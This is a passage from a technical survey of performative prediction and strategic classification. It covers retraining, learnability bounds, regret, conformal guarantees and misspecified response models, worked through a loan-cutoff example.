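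Retraining can fail even when people hardly respond. In another of their examples, the loss is a straight line in *θ* instead of a curve, so the best rule for any population is at one end of the allowed range. Even the slightest response then makes the opposite end best in the next round. Retraining therefore moves the rule back and forth between the ends forever, even though a stable rule exists in the middle.

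The theorem doesn't cover the score example because the loss is a count of errors, which is flat in some places and jumps in others, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The applicants' responses aren't the obstacle. If the cutoff moves by 0.1, the average applicant's presented score changes by at most 0.04, so *ε* is 0.4. A single applicant may suddenly give up, but only a few do so at any one step.

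### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable rule lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of every optimal rule. *L* is the most that the loss can change when a person's data change by one unit. The distance is therefore small when people respond weakly or the loss is steeply curved. In the bank example, if *θ* can be anything from 0 to 100 points, the formula allows a gap of up to 40 points, but the actual gap is about 8.

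A lender can increase *γ* by penalizing large weights in the loss. This makes convergence easier to guarantee and tightens the bound on the gap, but a heavy penalty stops the rule from making full use of informative features.

Even so, a stable rule is sometimes a poor substitute for the optimal one. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that the two can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, and that retraining then gives a provably worse rule than the optimal one.

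Finding the optimal rule usually means trying rules that look worse on the current records. A lender at 6 could publish 6.1 for one round and compare the actual errors. From the records at 6, the lender would expect the error to rise to 11%, but it falls to 9%. If the lender keeps moving up as long as the actual error falls, it will reach 7.

This works because the performative risk in the score example falls steadily on the way to 7. In other cases the risk may have several low points, and small steps can lead to one that isn't the lowest. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can curve downward, with its lowest values at the ends of the range, even when *εβ*/*γ* is below 1 and retraining converges.

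A lender then has to explore more widely, but it doesn't need to try every rule. In a method Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the lender publishes one rule and then calculates the loss of every other rule on the population it now sees. It doesn't know how much the population would shift under another rule, but the sensitivity *ε* limits that shift. It can therefore skip any rule that would have a higher loss than the best one so far even after the most favorable shift.

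### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records for 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record has ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they have. The lender used logistic regression with a penalty for large weights to estimate each person's probability of default.

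The applicants want the lowest possible predicted risk, and the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. Under these assumptions, everyone shifts each changeable feature by *ε* times its weight, in whichever direction lowers the prediction, but this doesn't affect anyone's chance of repaying.

Perdomo and colleagues ran the simulation with *ε* set to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values and diverged for large ones. In a version with two features, retraining led to a stable rule close to the optimal one when people responded weakly, but the rule oscillated when they responded strongly.

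Only the smallest value, 0.01, meets the theorem's condition. At that value, a feature with a weight of 1 shifts by a hundredth of its standard deviation, so the guarantee covers a population that barely responds. For stronger responses, the lender would have to try retraining to see whether it works. The simulated response is also smoother than the one a real approval cutoff would produce.

### Slow responses and the timing of retraining

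The theorem assumes that people have finished responding before the lender retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that responding may take hours for drivers using a navigation app and years for loan applicants. In some models, only part of the population responds in each round.

Suppose that each year, half of the applicants who could gain from gaming the rule but haven't yet learned how to do so learn. With a cutoff of 5, the lender's error is 10% in the first year, 15% in the second and 17.5% in the third, and it approaches 20% over time. A lender that judges the rule by its first year will underestimate the long-run error by half.

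The rule-maker also has to decide how many records to collect before publishing a new rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare updating after every record with waiting for a growing batch. Both approaches reach the stable rule under the theorem's condition. Waiting requires fewer rule changes but more records in total. Waiting works better when people respond strongly, and updating after every record works better when they respond weakly.

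### The slower player leads

The standard model assumes that people respond immediately to the current rule, so the rule-maker moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on who adapts faster.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can adjust their messages to it, so the email provider leads and the spammers follow. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers lead instead. They gain little from beating today's filter, because later versions will judge most of the week's messages. They do better to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has adapted.

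Zrnic and colleagues cite a case in which ride-sharing drivers seem to have worked this out. The drivers logged off together so that the platform's algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on to collect the higher fares.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the losses, a rule-maker that updates much more slowly than people do can reach the best rule it could choose by moving first. If the rule-maker updates much faster than people do, they can reach the best outcome they could get by moving first. A platform that can choose how often it updates can therefore choose which side has the role of first mover.

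They also find cases where both sides do better if people lead. In one, a rule-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression on a feature with a true weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and people can raise the feature by up to 2 units. If everyone raises it by *m*, the best retrained weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), so raising it adds *m*/(1 + *m*²) to each prediction. People who follow take the weight as given and raise the feature by the full 2 units, which adds 0.4. People who lead know that the weight will fall, so they stop at 1 unit, which adds 0.5 and reduces the rule-maker's extra loss from 0.4 to 0.25.

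This result depends on the regression having no constant term. Since everyone raises the feature by the same amount, a rule with a constant term could subtract the increase and predict as well as before, regardless of who leads.

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where only people with the unfavorable label can change their features. Neither side does worse when people lead, and sometimes both do better. In simulations where people could change their features by at most 2 units, both sides did better with people leading when 10% or 50% of people had the favorable label. Who led made no difference when 90% had the favorable label or when the limit was 1 unit.

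In the score example, the lender gains nothing by following, because it already makes no errors when it leads with a cutoff of 7. The applicants would prefer to lead. Suppose everyone between 4 and 5 adds exactly 1 point and nobody else changes anything. Half the applicants at each presented score between 5 and 6 are then qualified. No cutoff does better than 5, so a lender that keeps its cutoff in a tie stays at 5. It accepts 60% of applicants, and no qualified person has to spend anything.

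But the applicants would have to coordinate. Someone at 4.2 can save a fifth of a point by stopping at 5 instead of going on to 5.2. If everyone does this, they form a cluster at 5 and the lender raises its cutoff. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole population as one player, an assumption that fits organized drivers better than thousands of separate loan applicants.

### Regret that takes responses into account

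A lender will make mistakes while it learns. Researchers usually measure these mistakes by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single rule in hindsight. Ordinary regret compares all rules on the same records. If the lender has processed 1,000 applicants with a cutoff of 6, it has made about 100 errors. No other cutoff does better on the scores those applicants presented, so the lender's ordinary regret is zero.

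Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, use Stackelberg regret instead, which lets people respond differently to the alternative rule. If *wₜ* is the rule in round *t* and *x̂ₜ*(*w*) is what that round's person would present to rule *w*, the Stackelberg regret is

Σ loss(*x̂ₜ*(*wₜ*), *wₜ*) − min over *w* of Σ loss(*x̂ₜ*(*w*), *w*).

Under a cutoff of 7, the same 1,000 applicants would have presented different scores, and the lender would have made no errors. The lender's Stackelberg regret is therefore about 100.

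A lender can't calculate this figure from its records. An applicant who presents a score of 6 may have started at 4.5 or 5.5, and she would have gone on to 7 only if she had started at 5.5. Dong and colleagues assume that the learner sees only the features people present and, afterwards, their labels, not their original features or costs, which can differ from person to person.

Their algorithm gets around this by publishing a slightly altered version of its current rule each round and using the resulting loss to estimate how to adjust the rule. For people who don't respond to the rule, it can calculate the adjustment exactly, because their features would have been the same under any rule.

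The algorithm therefore learns faster when fewer people are strategic. If everyone is strategic, the guaranteed average regret falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of people, so halving it takes 16 times as many people. If nobody is strategic, it falls in inverse proportion to the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of people, but only if the cost of a change grows faster than the change itself, as squared distance does, and people value every increase in their score. The score example meets neither condition, because each point costs the same and applicants care only about reaching the cutoff.

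Dong and colleagues also assume that only people with the unfavorable label respond. Otherwise, they argue, the best spam filter might require legitimate senders to rewrite their emails. This assumption has a large effect in the score example. If qualified applicants never raise their scores, the lender gains nothing by raising the cutoff from 5 to 7. The error stays at 20% throughout that range because raising the cutoff excludes as many qualified applicants as unqualified ones.

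### People who expect the next rule

Each person in Dong and colleagues' model responds only to the current rule, but a spammer who comes back every day also has reason to consider later rules, because the messages he sends today will be used to train them. He might hold back a new trick until it matters, or send decoys so that the filter learns the wrong patterns.

A single loan applicant has almost no influence on the next cutoff, so she may as well game the current one. But if a broker prepares thousands of applications and all of his clients raise their scores to exactly 5, they help form the cluster that makes the lender raise its cutoff. He may do better by coaching fewer of them this year.

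The rule-maker can weaken this motive by waiting before it trains on new records. If each year of delay reduces a gain's value to the broker by 20%, a gain ten years away is worth about 11% of the same gain today. But a lender that waits ten years also keeps making the same mistakes in the meantime.

### Convergence theorems without real distribution maps

Researchers have extended the convergence results to many other settings since 2020. Kehrenberg and colleagues cover settings with several competing institutions, with populations that remember earlier rules, and with people who respond to a rule's decisions because they can't see its parameters. Retraining converges in each under suitable conditions.

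According to the survey, no known dataset records how a real population's distribution changes from one deployed rule to another. Such a dataset would cover only the rules that had been tried, and trying more on real applicants could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments therefore take a real dataset and add an assumed response, usually the best response from strategic classification. The Kenyan phone experiment did measure responses, but mostly to payments for one behavior at a time.

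Kehrenberg and colleagues also doubt that repeated retraining is practical where each round requires a lot of new data and a long wait. A navigation service can collect data on how traffic adjusts within hours and retrain on it. A lender that has to wait years for repayments would need to simulate most of the rounds. The simulation would require knowing how applicants respond, and retraining was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

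## Can accuracy be guaranteed for the population a rule creates?

A lender that knows how applicants will respond to a cutoff can use old records to guarantee the cutoff's accuracy before making any loans under it, provided that the response doesn't change who repays. If the lender relies on retraining instead, it finds out how accurate the cutoff is only when the loans fall due.

### Three ways to count errors

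Write *x* for a person's features before responding to a rule *f*, and *xᶠ* for the features they present afterwards. Their label is *y* before the response and *yᶠ* after it. The same rule then has three error rates:

- The original error is the probability that *f*(*x*) differs from *y*. A lender measures this when it runs a rule on old records.
- The strategic error is the probability that *f*(*xᶠ*) differs from *y*. It applies when people only game the rule, and it equals the performative risk if the loss counts errors.
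- The improvement-aware error is the probability that *f*(*xᶠ*) differs from *yᶠ*. It applies when labels may change too.

In the score example, the three error rates are as follows. The last column assumes that anyone who reaches 5 will repay.

| Cutoff | Original error | Strategic error | Improvement-aware error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
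| 7 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A rule's original error is a poor guide to its strategic error or its error when people improve. Cutoffs of 4 and 6 have the same original error, but the cutoff of 4 has three times the strategic error, and only the cutoff of 6 makes no errors when people improve.

However, the original error of one rule can equal the strategic error of another. In the table, the strategic error at a threshold of 7 equals the original error at 5, and the strategic error at 8 equals the original error at 6. Shrivastava and colleagues prove this for linear rules with non-negative weights, when each feature has a fixed cost per unit. In each case the threshold rises by the most that anyone would add to their score, as when the lender publishes 7 to admit applicants whose original score is at least 5.

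### Testing a rule before anyone responds to it

With other rules and costs, a lender can estimate the strategic error directly if it knows the response model and has a random sample of records from the original distribution. For each past borrower, it works out what that person would have presented to the proposed rule *f*, applies *f* to the result and compares the decision with the recorded label. The share of wrong decisions is the estimate. The lender can test a different rule on the same records by recalculating the responses.

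Each rule induces its own distribution, but every induced distribution comes from the same original one. Applying the response model to a random sample of the original distribution gives a random sample of whichever induced distribution the lender wants to study. Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 relies on the same step. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who knows the distribution map well enough can simulate as many deployments as they like.

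Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With *n* independent records, the probability is at most *δ* that the true error exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

For 2,000 records and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. If the lender tests a cutoff of 6 and finds 200 wrong decisions among 2,000 records, it can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 12.7%. (A margin that holds in both directions is 3.0 points.) The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the population or the complexity of the rule. Halving the margin takes four times as many records.

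The lender must fix the rule before looking at these records. If it tries 1,000 rules on them and keeps the best, that rule may have scored well by chance. For a guarantee that holds for all 1,000 rules at once, the lender can divide *δ* by 1,000, which widens the margin to 5.0 points.

The records must also show people's original features, and the people in them must resemble future applicants. If the response model is wrong, 2,000 records give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The calculation also assumes each person responds independently, so it doesn't fit applicants who compete for places in a ranking.

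### Why old records can't test improvement

With a cutoff of 5, the lender's error is 20% if applicants game the rule and zero if they really improve. The old records are the same either way, so the lender cannot predict the error from them alone.

The data don't include the label a person would have after changing her features. A record shows that someone with a score of 4 defaulted, but not whether she would have repaid after raising it to 5. Shrivastava and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the link between features and labels stays the same.

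Their test changes some of the old labels to match. Suppose 30% of people with a borrower's original features repay, compared with 45% of people with her new ones. The test keeps the label of every borrower who repaid and changes a defaulter's label with probability (0.45 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 21%. Among 100 such borrowers, this relabels an average of 15 of the 70 defaulters as having repaid, which brings the total who repaid to the required 45.

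If the lender knows these chances exactly, the number of records it needs to find a nearly optimal linear rule grows in proportion to the number of features. In practice it has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. More old records improve the estimates, but the lender can't tell from them whether the 45% applies to people who have only just acquired the features.

The lender can use a rule to learn how accurate it is for the population it creates. Once the loans have fallen due, 2,000 new cases with known outcomes give the same margin of 2.7 points, but only for the rule that was in force.

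### Choosing from infinitely many rules

A lender that chooses weights for several features has infinitely many rules to compare, so it can't divide *δ* by their number. Learning theorists instead measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of people that the rules can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two people and reject the higher-scoring one. Linear rules on *d* features have a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

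The number of records needed to get within *ε* of the best rule in the class grows in proportion to the VC dimension divided by *ε*². If the dimension is infinite, no number of records is enough for every population.

To use this theory when people respond, researchers replace each rule with its effect on people's original features. For example, a published cutoff of 7 admits everyone who starts at 5 or above. The effects of all the rules in a class form the induced class. Finding the rule with the lowest strategic error then means finding the member of the induced class with the lowest ordinary error on the original records.

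The strategic VC dimension is essentially the VC dimension of this induced class. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* proves that learning is possible when this dimension is finite, and calculates it for several kinds of cost.

If costs are separable, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, however complicated the rules are. When everyone wants to be accepted, each rule acts as a cutoff on a single number, as in Hardt and colleagues' argument, so the dimension is at most 1. But some people may prefer to be rejected. The paper's example is workers without paid leave who avoided COVID-19 tests for fear of losing income. For them, the rule acts as a second cutoff, which raises the limit to 2.

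For linear rules on *d* features, the strategic VC dimension is at most *d* + 1 if a given change in features has the same cost for everyone. It can be infinite, even with two features, if each person has their own cost function. Suppose people are near the center of a circle, and each rule's boundary touches the circle at a different point. Each person's cost function may let them reach a different set of these points, so with enough rules, the class can sort any number of such people in every possible way.

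### A simple class that becomes impossible to learn

A class that is easy to learn may not stay easy when people can move, even if everyone can move only a short, fixed distance. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even for a single score and a class with a VC dimension of 1.

A small version of the example has three people, with scores of 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and one rule for each group we might want to accept. The rule for persons 1 and 3 accepts only the scores 1.101 and 3.101. The rule for persons 1 and 2 accepts only 1.110 and 2.110. The digits after the decimal point encode the group, with a 1 for each person in it and a 0 for each person outside it, so no two rules accept the same score.

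If nobody moves, these rules can't produce every possible combination of acceptances and rejections for even two people. That would require one rule that accepts both people and another that accepts only the first. Both rules would then accept the first person's score, but no two of these rules accept the same score.

If everyone can move by up to a third of a point, the class can sort the three people in all eight ways. The rule for persons 1 and 3 accepts 1.101, which person 1 can reach, and 3.101, which person 3 can reach, but nothing within reach of person 2. Each of the other rules also accepts exactly the group it encodes. The same construction works for any number of people. Filmus and colleagues combine these constructions into a single class that has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite strategic VC dimension for any fixed distance that people can move.

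No lender would use rules that accept a few isolated scores and hide a code in the decimals. Filmus and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that one formula with a fixed number of adjustable parameters describe all the rules, and that another describe which profiles a person can move to. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. A person is accepted after responding if an accepted profile is within reach. Adding this condition to the formulas gives a formula of the same kind, so the induced class is also learnable.

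This covers linear rules, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, along with most standard distance measures. The general theorem gives no bound on how many records are enough, but Filmus and colleagues give explicit bounds for a large group of cases.

Limiting the number of possible moves also preserves learnability. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person with any given profile can switch to at most *k* others. A class with VC dimension *d* then has a strategic VC dimension of about *d* log *k*. Ignoring constants, a thousand possible moves multiply the number of records needed by about seven. If the number of moves is unlimited, some classes that are otherwise extremely easy to learn become unlearnable.

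A lender that sees only altered features can get the same guarantee by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone while it collects its sample. Hutton and colleagues' algorithm sometimes accepts everyone. But that means paying for all the defaults, and a lender that rejects everyone never learns who would have repaid.

### When improvement makes learning easier or harder

Neither kind of VC dimension determines what a rule-maker can learn when people really improve. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which anyone can acquire any profile, so a lender needs only one good borrower's record. If the lender accepts only that borrower's profile, everyone will adopt it and become able to repay, and the rule will make no errors. If at least 1% of people are qualified, 300 random records have about a 95% chance of including a good borrower.

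In another example from Attias and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1. People with scores between ¼ and ¾ can't change them, and all are qualified except anyone at one unknown point *b*. Everyone else is unqualified but can move to any score. The paper assumes that people who can choose between several accepted scores may choose the worst one for the lender, so if a rule accepts *b*, half the population may move there and default. A finite sample will almost certainly not include *b*, so the lender must either risk accepting it or accept only a narrow range of scores and turn away many good borrowers. The expected error is at least 25% however many records the lender has.

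Attias and colleagues show that learning is possible if the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two rules in the class, some rule in the class accepts exactly the people they both accept. The lender can then publish the strictest rule that accepts every good borrower in its records. This rule never accepts an unqualified profile, because the true rule also accepts all those borrowers and is at least as lenient. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* extends the theory to noisy labels, where a single repaid loan no longer proves that a profile is safe.

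### Applicants who arrive one at a time

The guarantees so far assume that past borrowers and future applicants come from the same original distribution. Online learning drops this assumption and limits the total number of mistakes on any sequence of people.

Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect. If nobody responds to the rules, the rule-maker can decide each case by majority vote among the rules that haven't yet been wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the rule-maker makes at most nine mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this method can fail completely when people do respond.

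Suppose each applicant holds at most one of 1,000 certificates, and each candidate rule accepts a different certificate. People without a certificate can get any of them. People with one can leave it off the form but can't swap it for another. One of the certificates is the right one, and people who start with it or with no certificate are qualified. The rest aren't.

Suppose a qualified applicant arrives without a certificate. Since 999 of the 1,000 candidate rules reject any given certificate, the majority vote accepts no certificate and turns her away. But each candidate rule would have admitted her if it had been deployed, because she would have got the certificate it accepts. The mistake therefore eliminates no rules, and the rule-maker can repeat it forever.

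If the rule-maker accepts a certificate, an unqualified applicant who already holds it may get in, and that mistake rules out only that one certificate. Accepting people without a certificate doesn't help, since unqualified applicants can omit theirs. In the worst case, the rule-maker makes 999 mistakes before it finds the right certificate.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if some profile allows *k* moves, no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than *k* − 1 mistakes. If one of the rules is perfect, the number of mistakes their algorithm makes is at most about *k* times the logarithm of the number of rules. If no rule is perfect, it may make about *k* times as many mistakes as the best rule, and no deterministic method can do much better.

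The accuracy a rule-maker can guarantee depends heavily on when it sees people's original features. In the ordinary online setting, the smallest number of mistakes that any method can guarantee equals the Littlestone dimension, *d*, of the class of rules. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) extends this measure to people who respond to the rule. Cohen and colleagues show that if each person has *k* possible moves, the number of mistakes grows as *d* log *k* when the rule-maker sees the person's original features before choosing a rule, and as *d* times *k* when it sees only the altered ones. With a thousand possible moves, these are about 7*d* and 1,000*d*, ignoring constants. A lender may see the original features if customers give their income when they ask about mortgage rates, before they have adjusted anything.

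With linear rules, the number of mistakes can stay finite even if people can change their features in infinitely many ways. Shen and colleagues assume that there is a gap between qualified and unqualified people's original features and that the rule-maker knows the cost of changing them. After seeing each label, their algorithm estimates what the person's original features might have been and adjusts the rule accordingly. They prove limits on the number of mistakes and on how many people ever change their features. An earlier algorithm also limits mistakes but can leave people gaming the rule forever.

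### Guarantees that need no model of the data

Another approach, conformal prediction, lets the rule-maker admit when it can't tell which label is right. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a loan applicant, the set may be "will repay," "will default" or both. To build these sets, the lender takes records it didn't use for training and scores how badly each true label fits the model's prediction. It finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores fall below, then gives each new applicant every label that scores below the cutoff.

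The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a worse model produces more sets that contain both labels. But it requires new applicants to come from the same distribution as the held-out records, which is no longer true once applicants respond to the rule.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) restores the guarantee by having the lender list the responses it considers possible. For each record, the lender uses the worst misfit any of these responses could produce. The sets then contain the true label with the chosen probability under every response on the list. In the score example, suppose the lender knows only that applicants may have added anything from 0 to 2 points. Someone who presents 7 or more must have started at 5 or above, so the set is "will repay." Someone who presents less than 5 gets "will default." Anyone in between gets both labels,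 because they could have started on either side of 5.

This method needs original records and fixed labels, but no data from after deployment. If the true response isn't on the list, the guarantee weakens with the distance between that response and the closest one listed. Csillag and colleagues measure this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This measure is so strict that if the lender assumes everyone adds exactly 2 points and they actually add 1.9, the distance is the largest possible and the guarantee is useless. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including some randomness in the assumed responses.

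In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) want the sets to be right once retraining has settled at a performatively stable rule. Their method does not need a list of responses. The lender retrains until it is close to a stable rule, fixes the rule, and then collects fresh labeled records to set the level of misfit. They limit how strongly the population can react by assuming that moving the rule by one unit changes the probability of any event by at most *L*.

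If *L* is below 1, the lender needs about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as many records as it would if nobody responded. That is 4 times as many for an *L* of 0.5 and 100 times as many for 0.9. In the bank example, the default rate moves by 0.2 points for each point the prediction moves, so *L* is 0.2 and the bank needs about 1.6 times as many.

If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful sets for every population. Suppose one population's default rate is always 0.1 points above whatever the bank predicts, and another's is always 0.1 points below. Retraining pushes the prediction up to 99.9% in the first population and down to 0.1% in the second. But for any given prediction, the two default rates differ by at most 0.2 points. For any number of records, we can choose a gap too small for the bank to detect, so the bank must include both labels in its sets to be safe.

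The condition on *L* rules out the score example. With a cutoff of 5, a fifth of applicants present a score of exactly 5, but with a cutoff of 5.001 none do. A tiny change in the rule changes the probability of an event by 20 percentage points, so no finite *L* works. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, nobody changes their score, but getting the loan affects whether people repay. A small change in the cutoff therefore affects only the few people whose loan decision changes. The paper's guarantee suits that kind of feedback better than it suits applicants who gather at a cutoff.

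Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, aim to keep a chosen kind of error below a limit while the lender is still searching for a good cutoff. The lender starts with a cutoff so strict that it causes no such errors and then relaxes it in steps. It takes a step only if

measured error + sampling margin + *τ* × size of step ≤ limit.

The lender measures the new cutoff's error on people who responded to the current cutoff. The last term allows for their response to the new cutoff. *τ* must be at least as large as the population's true sensitivity.

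In the score example, suppose the lender starts at 10 and wants bad loans to go to at most 10% of applicants. Ignore sampling error and set *τ* to 0.1 per point. Unqualified applicants don't try to reach a cutoff of 10, so the lender predicts from its records that there would be no bad loans at any cutoff down to 5. The last term still limits the lender to a step of 1 point. It moves to 9, 8, 7 and then 6, where bad loans reach exactly 10%, and stops. Without the last term, the lender would have moved straight from 10 to 4, expecting 10% bad loans but getting 30%.

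Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every cutoff in the sequence keeps the error within its limit and the last one brings the error close to that limit. They tested the method on credit records with simulated responses, using 2,000 records per step, and the error stayed below its limit when *τ* was large enough.

The limit doesn't cover good applicants whom the lender rejects, and there are many of them in the early steps. To measure the effect of a lower cutoff, the lender also has to know whether people below the current one would repay, so it must lend to some of them anyway. If loans take a year to fall due, lowering the cutoff from 10 to 6 takes four years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown, and suggest using knowledge of the field to estimate its range and then choosing a *τ* that is high enough.

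## What if the assumed response is wrong, and how would anyone know?

In the score example, a published cutoff of 7 makes no errors only because applicants will raise their scores by as much as 2 points. If they will raise them by as much as *r* points instead, the cutoff admits everyone who starts above 7 − *r* and misclassifies |*r* − 2|/10 of applicants. When *r* is 3, a tenth of applicants get loans they won't repay, and when *r* is 1, the lender turns away a tenth of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

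The lender may also be wrong about how many people respond. Suppose a share *p* of applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 points and the rest won't. A cutoff of 7 rejects the people between 5 and 7 who don't respond, an error of 0.2(1 − *p*). A cutoff of 5 accepts the people between 3 and 5 who do respond, an error of 0.2*p*.

| Share who respond | Error at 5 | Error at 6 | Error at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
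| 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 7 reduces the error only if more than half of applicants respond. In Georgia, about 30% of the households just above the line for benefits asked for a reassessment. If loan applicants responded at that rate, raising the cutoff would increase the error from 6% to 14%. A cutoff of 6 has an error of 10% however many applicants respond, so a lender who doesn't know the share might prefer it.

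### The trouble with perfect responses

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that the usual best-response model is a poor basis for choosing decision rules. The model predicts a gap in scores just below the cutoff and a cluster at it, but real scores often don't show this pattern. In American credit data from 2003, the distribution of scores looked continuous, even though lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but another study found no significant jump at the rounding points.

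New York's high-school exit exams showed a jump at the pass mark because teachers were nudging scores over it as they graded. The jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Students still wanted to pass, but they couldn't control their scores precisely. Clusters like those in Colombia and Georgia may therefore appear mainly where someone can control the recorded number.

Allowing costs to differ between people doesn't solve the problem. It changes who moves, but everyone who moves still goes exactly to the cutoff.

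The model's predictions about retraining can also fail if a few people don't respond. When everyone responds, the lender's cutoff rises from 5 and settles at 6. If a tenth of applicants never respond, the cutoff rises to 5.9, where the only people presenting scores between 5 and 5.9 are qualified applicants who didn't respond. On these records, a cutoff of 5 would have an error of 9.9%, compared with 10.8% at 5.9 and 10% at 6. The lender therefore returns to 5, but the actual error there is 18% once applicants respond to the new cutoff, and the cutoff starts rising again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for rules based on a single score, no stable cutoff exists if any share of people, however small, never responds and the rest respond perfectly.

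They also show that the best-response model leads to extreme rules. They consider every pattern of behavior in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses acceptance when the cutoff falls. Under mild assumptions, perfect best response gives the highest optimal cutoff of all these patterns, and so the highest social burden. In the score example, the optimal cutoff under perfect best response is 7, with a burden of 0.4 units. If fewer than half of applicants respond, the optimal cutoff is 5 and the burden is zero.

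Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker with several plausible models shouldn't choose the one that is hardest on qualified people. But a lenient cutoff also does harm if the strict model is right. At a cutoff of 5, a fifth of applicants would then take out loans they can't repay.

### People who aim slightly wrong

An alternative is the "noisy response" model, in which each person responds as if the rule were slightly different from the real one. These errors in perceiving the rule follow a bell curve centered on zero. They may come from misunderstanding the rule or from imperfect control over one's own features, so they persist even when the rule is public.

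In a simpler version, half of applicants aim half a point too low and the rest aim half a point too high. With a cutoff of 7, those who aim for 6.5 gain nothing, and the lender rejects all the qualified ones among them who started below 7. Those who aim for 7.5 get in if they started at 5.5 or above. The error is 12.5%, and any cutoff from 5 to 6.5 reduces it to 7.5%, so the lender can choose 5. No qualified applicant then needs to raise their score, although some who start between 5 and 5.5 will still do so because they aim too high.

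If the errors follow a bell curve, the cluster spreads into a smooth hump around the cutoff. A small change in the rule then changes the population only slightly. This guarantees that at least one rule is locally stable, meaning that no small adjustment to it looks better on the records collected under that rule. The guarantee holds even when some people never respond.

A rule-maker can estimate the size of the errors by asking people what they think the rule is, without putting a new rule in force. But the guarantee for a rule based on this estimate is weak. If the true standard deviation is *σ*, the estimate is *s* and there are *m* features, the lost accuracy is at most

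√(*m*|*σ*² − *s*²| / min(*σ*², *s*²)).

Even with a single feature and an estimate only 1% too high, the formula allows a loss of 14 percentage points. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the formula can't show that.

### Choosing a rule with a wrong model

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) examines how much a rule-maker loses by relying on a wrong response model. In the paper's method, the rule-maker deploys a variety of rules and records what happens. It then picks the best-fitting model from a chosen family and calculates which rule would be best if that model were true.

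They prove that the resulting rule's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all rules, between a rule's real error and the error that the family's best-fitting model predicts for it. The statistical error comes from fitting the model to limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the chosen rule's error and overestimate the best rule's.

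Suppose three-quarters of applicants add up to 2 points to their scores and the rest never respond, but the lender assumes that everyone adds up to the same *r*. Under that assumption, the cluster at the cutoff should contain *r*/10 of all applicants. The lender finds 15% there, concludes that *r* is 1.5 and publishes a cutoff of 6.5. It expects no errors but gets an error rate of 7.5%, whereas a cutoff of 7 would have given 5%. The loss is 2.5 percentage points, well within the 15 that the theorem allows.

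More data would not correct this mistake, because it would only narrow the estimate around the wrong *r*. With 2,000 records, the lender can already estimate the *r* that fits the cluster to within about 0.3 points at 95% confidence. The theorem is most useful when the model is nearly right. If the model describes 90% of people correctly, the lost accuracy is at most 20 points plus twice the statistical error, however the other 10% behave.

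Methods that assume no response model avoid misspecification but learn much more slowly. For a rule with nine adjustable weights, one such method needs about 1,000 times as much data to halve its guaranteed excess error, while halving the statistical part of Lin and Zrnic's bound for the plug-in method takes about four times as much. In their simulations with a wrong cost function, the plug-in method quickly settled on a rule somewhat worse than the best, and a model-free method improved slowly.

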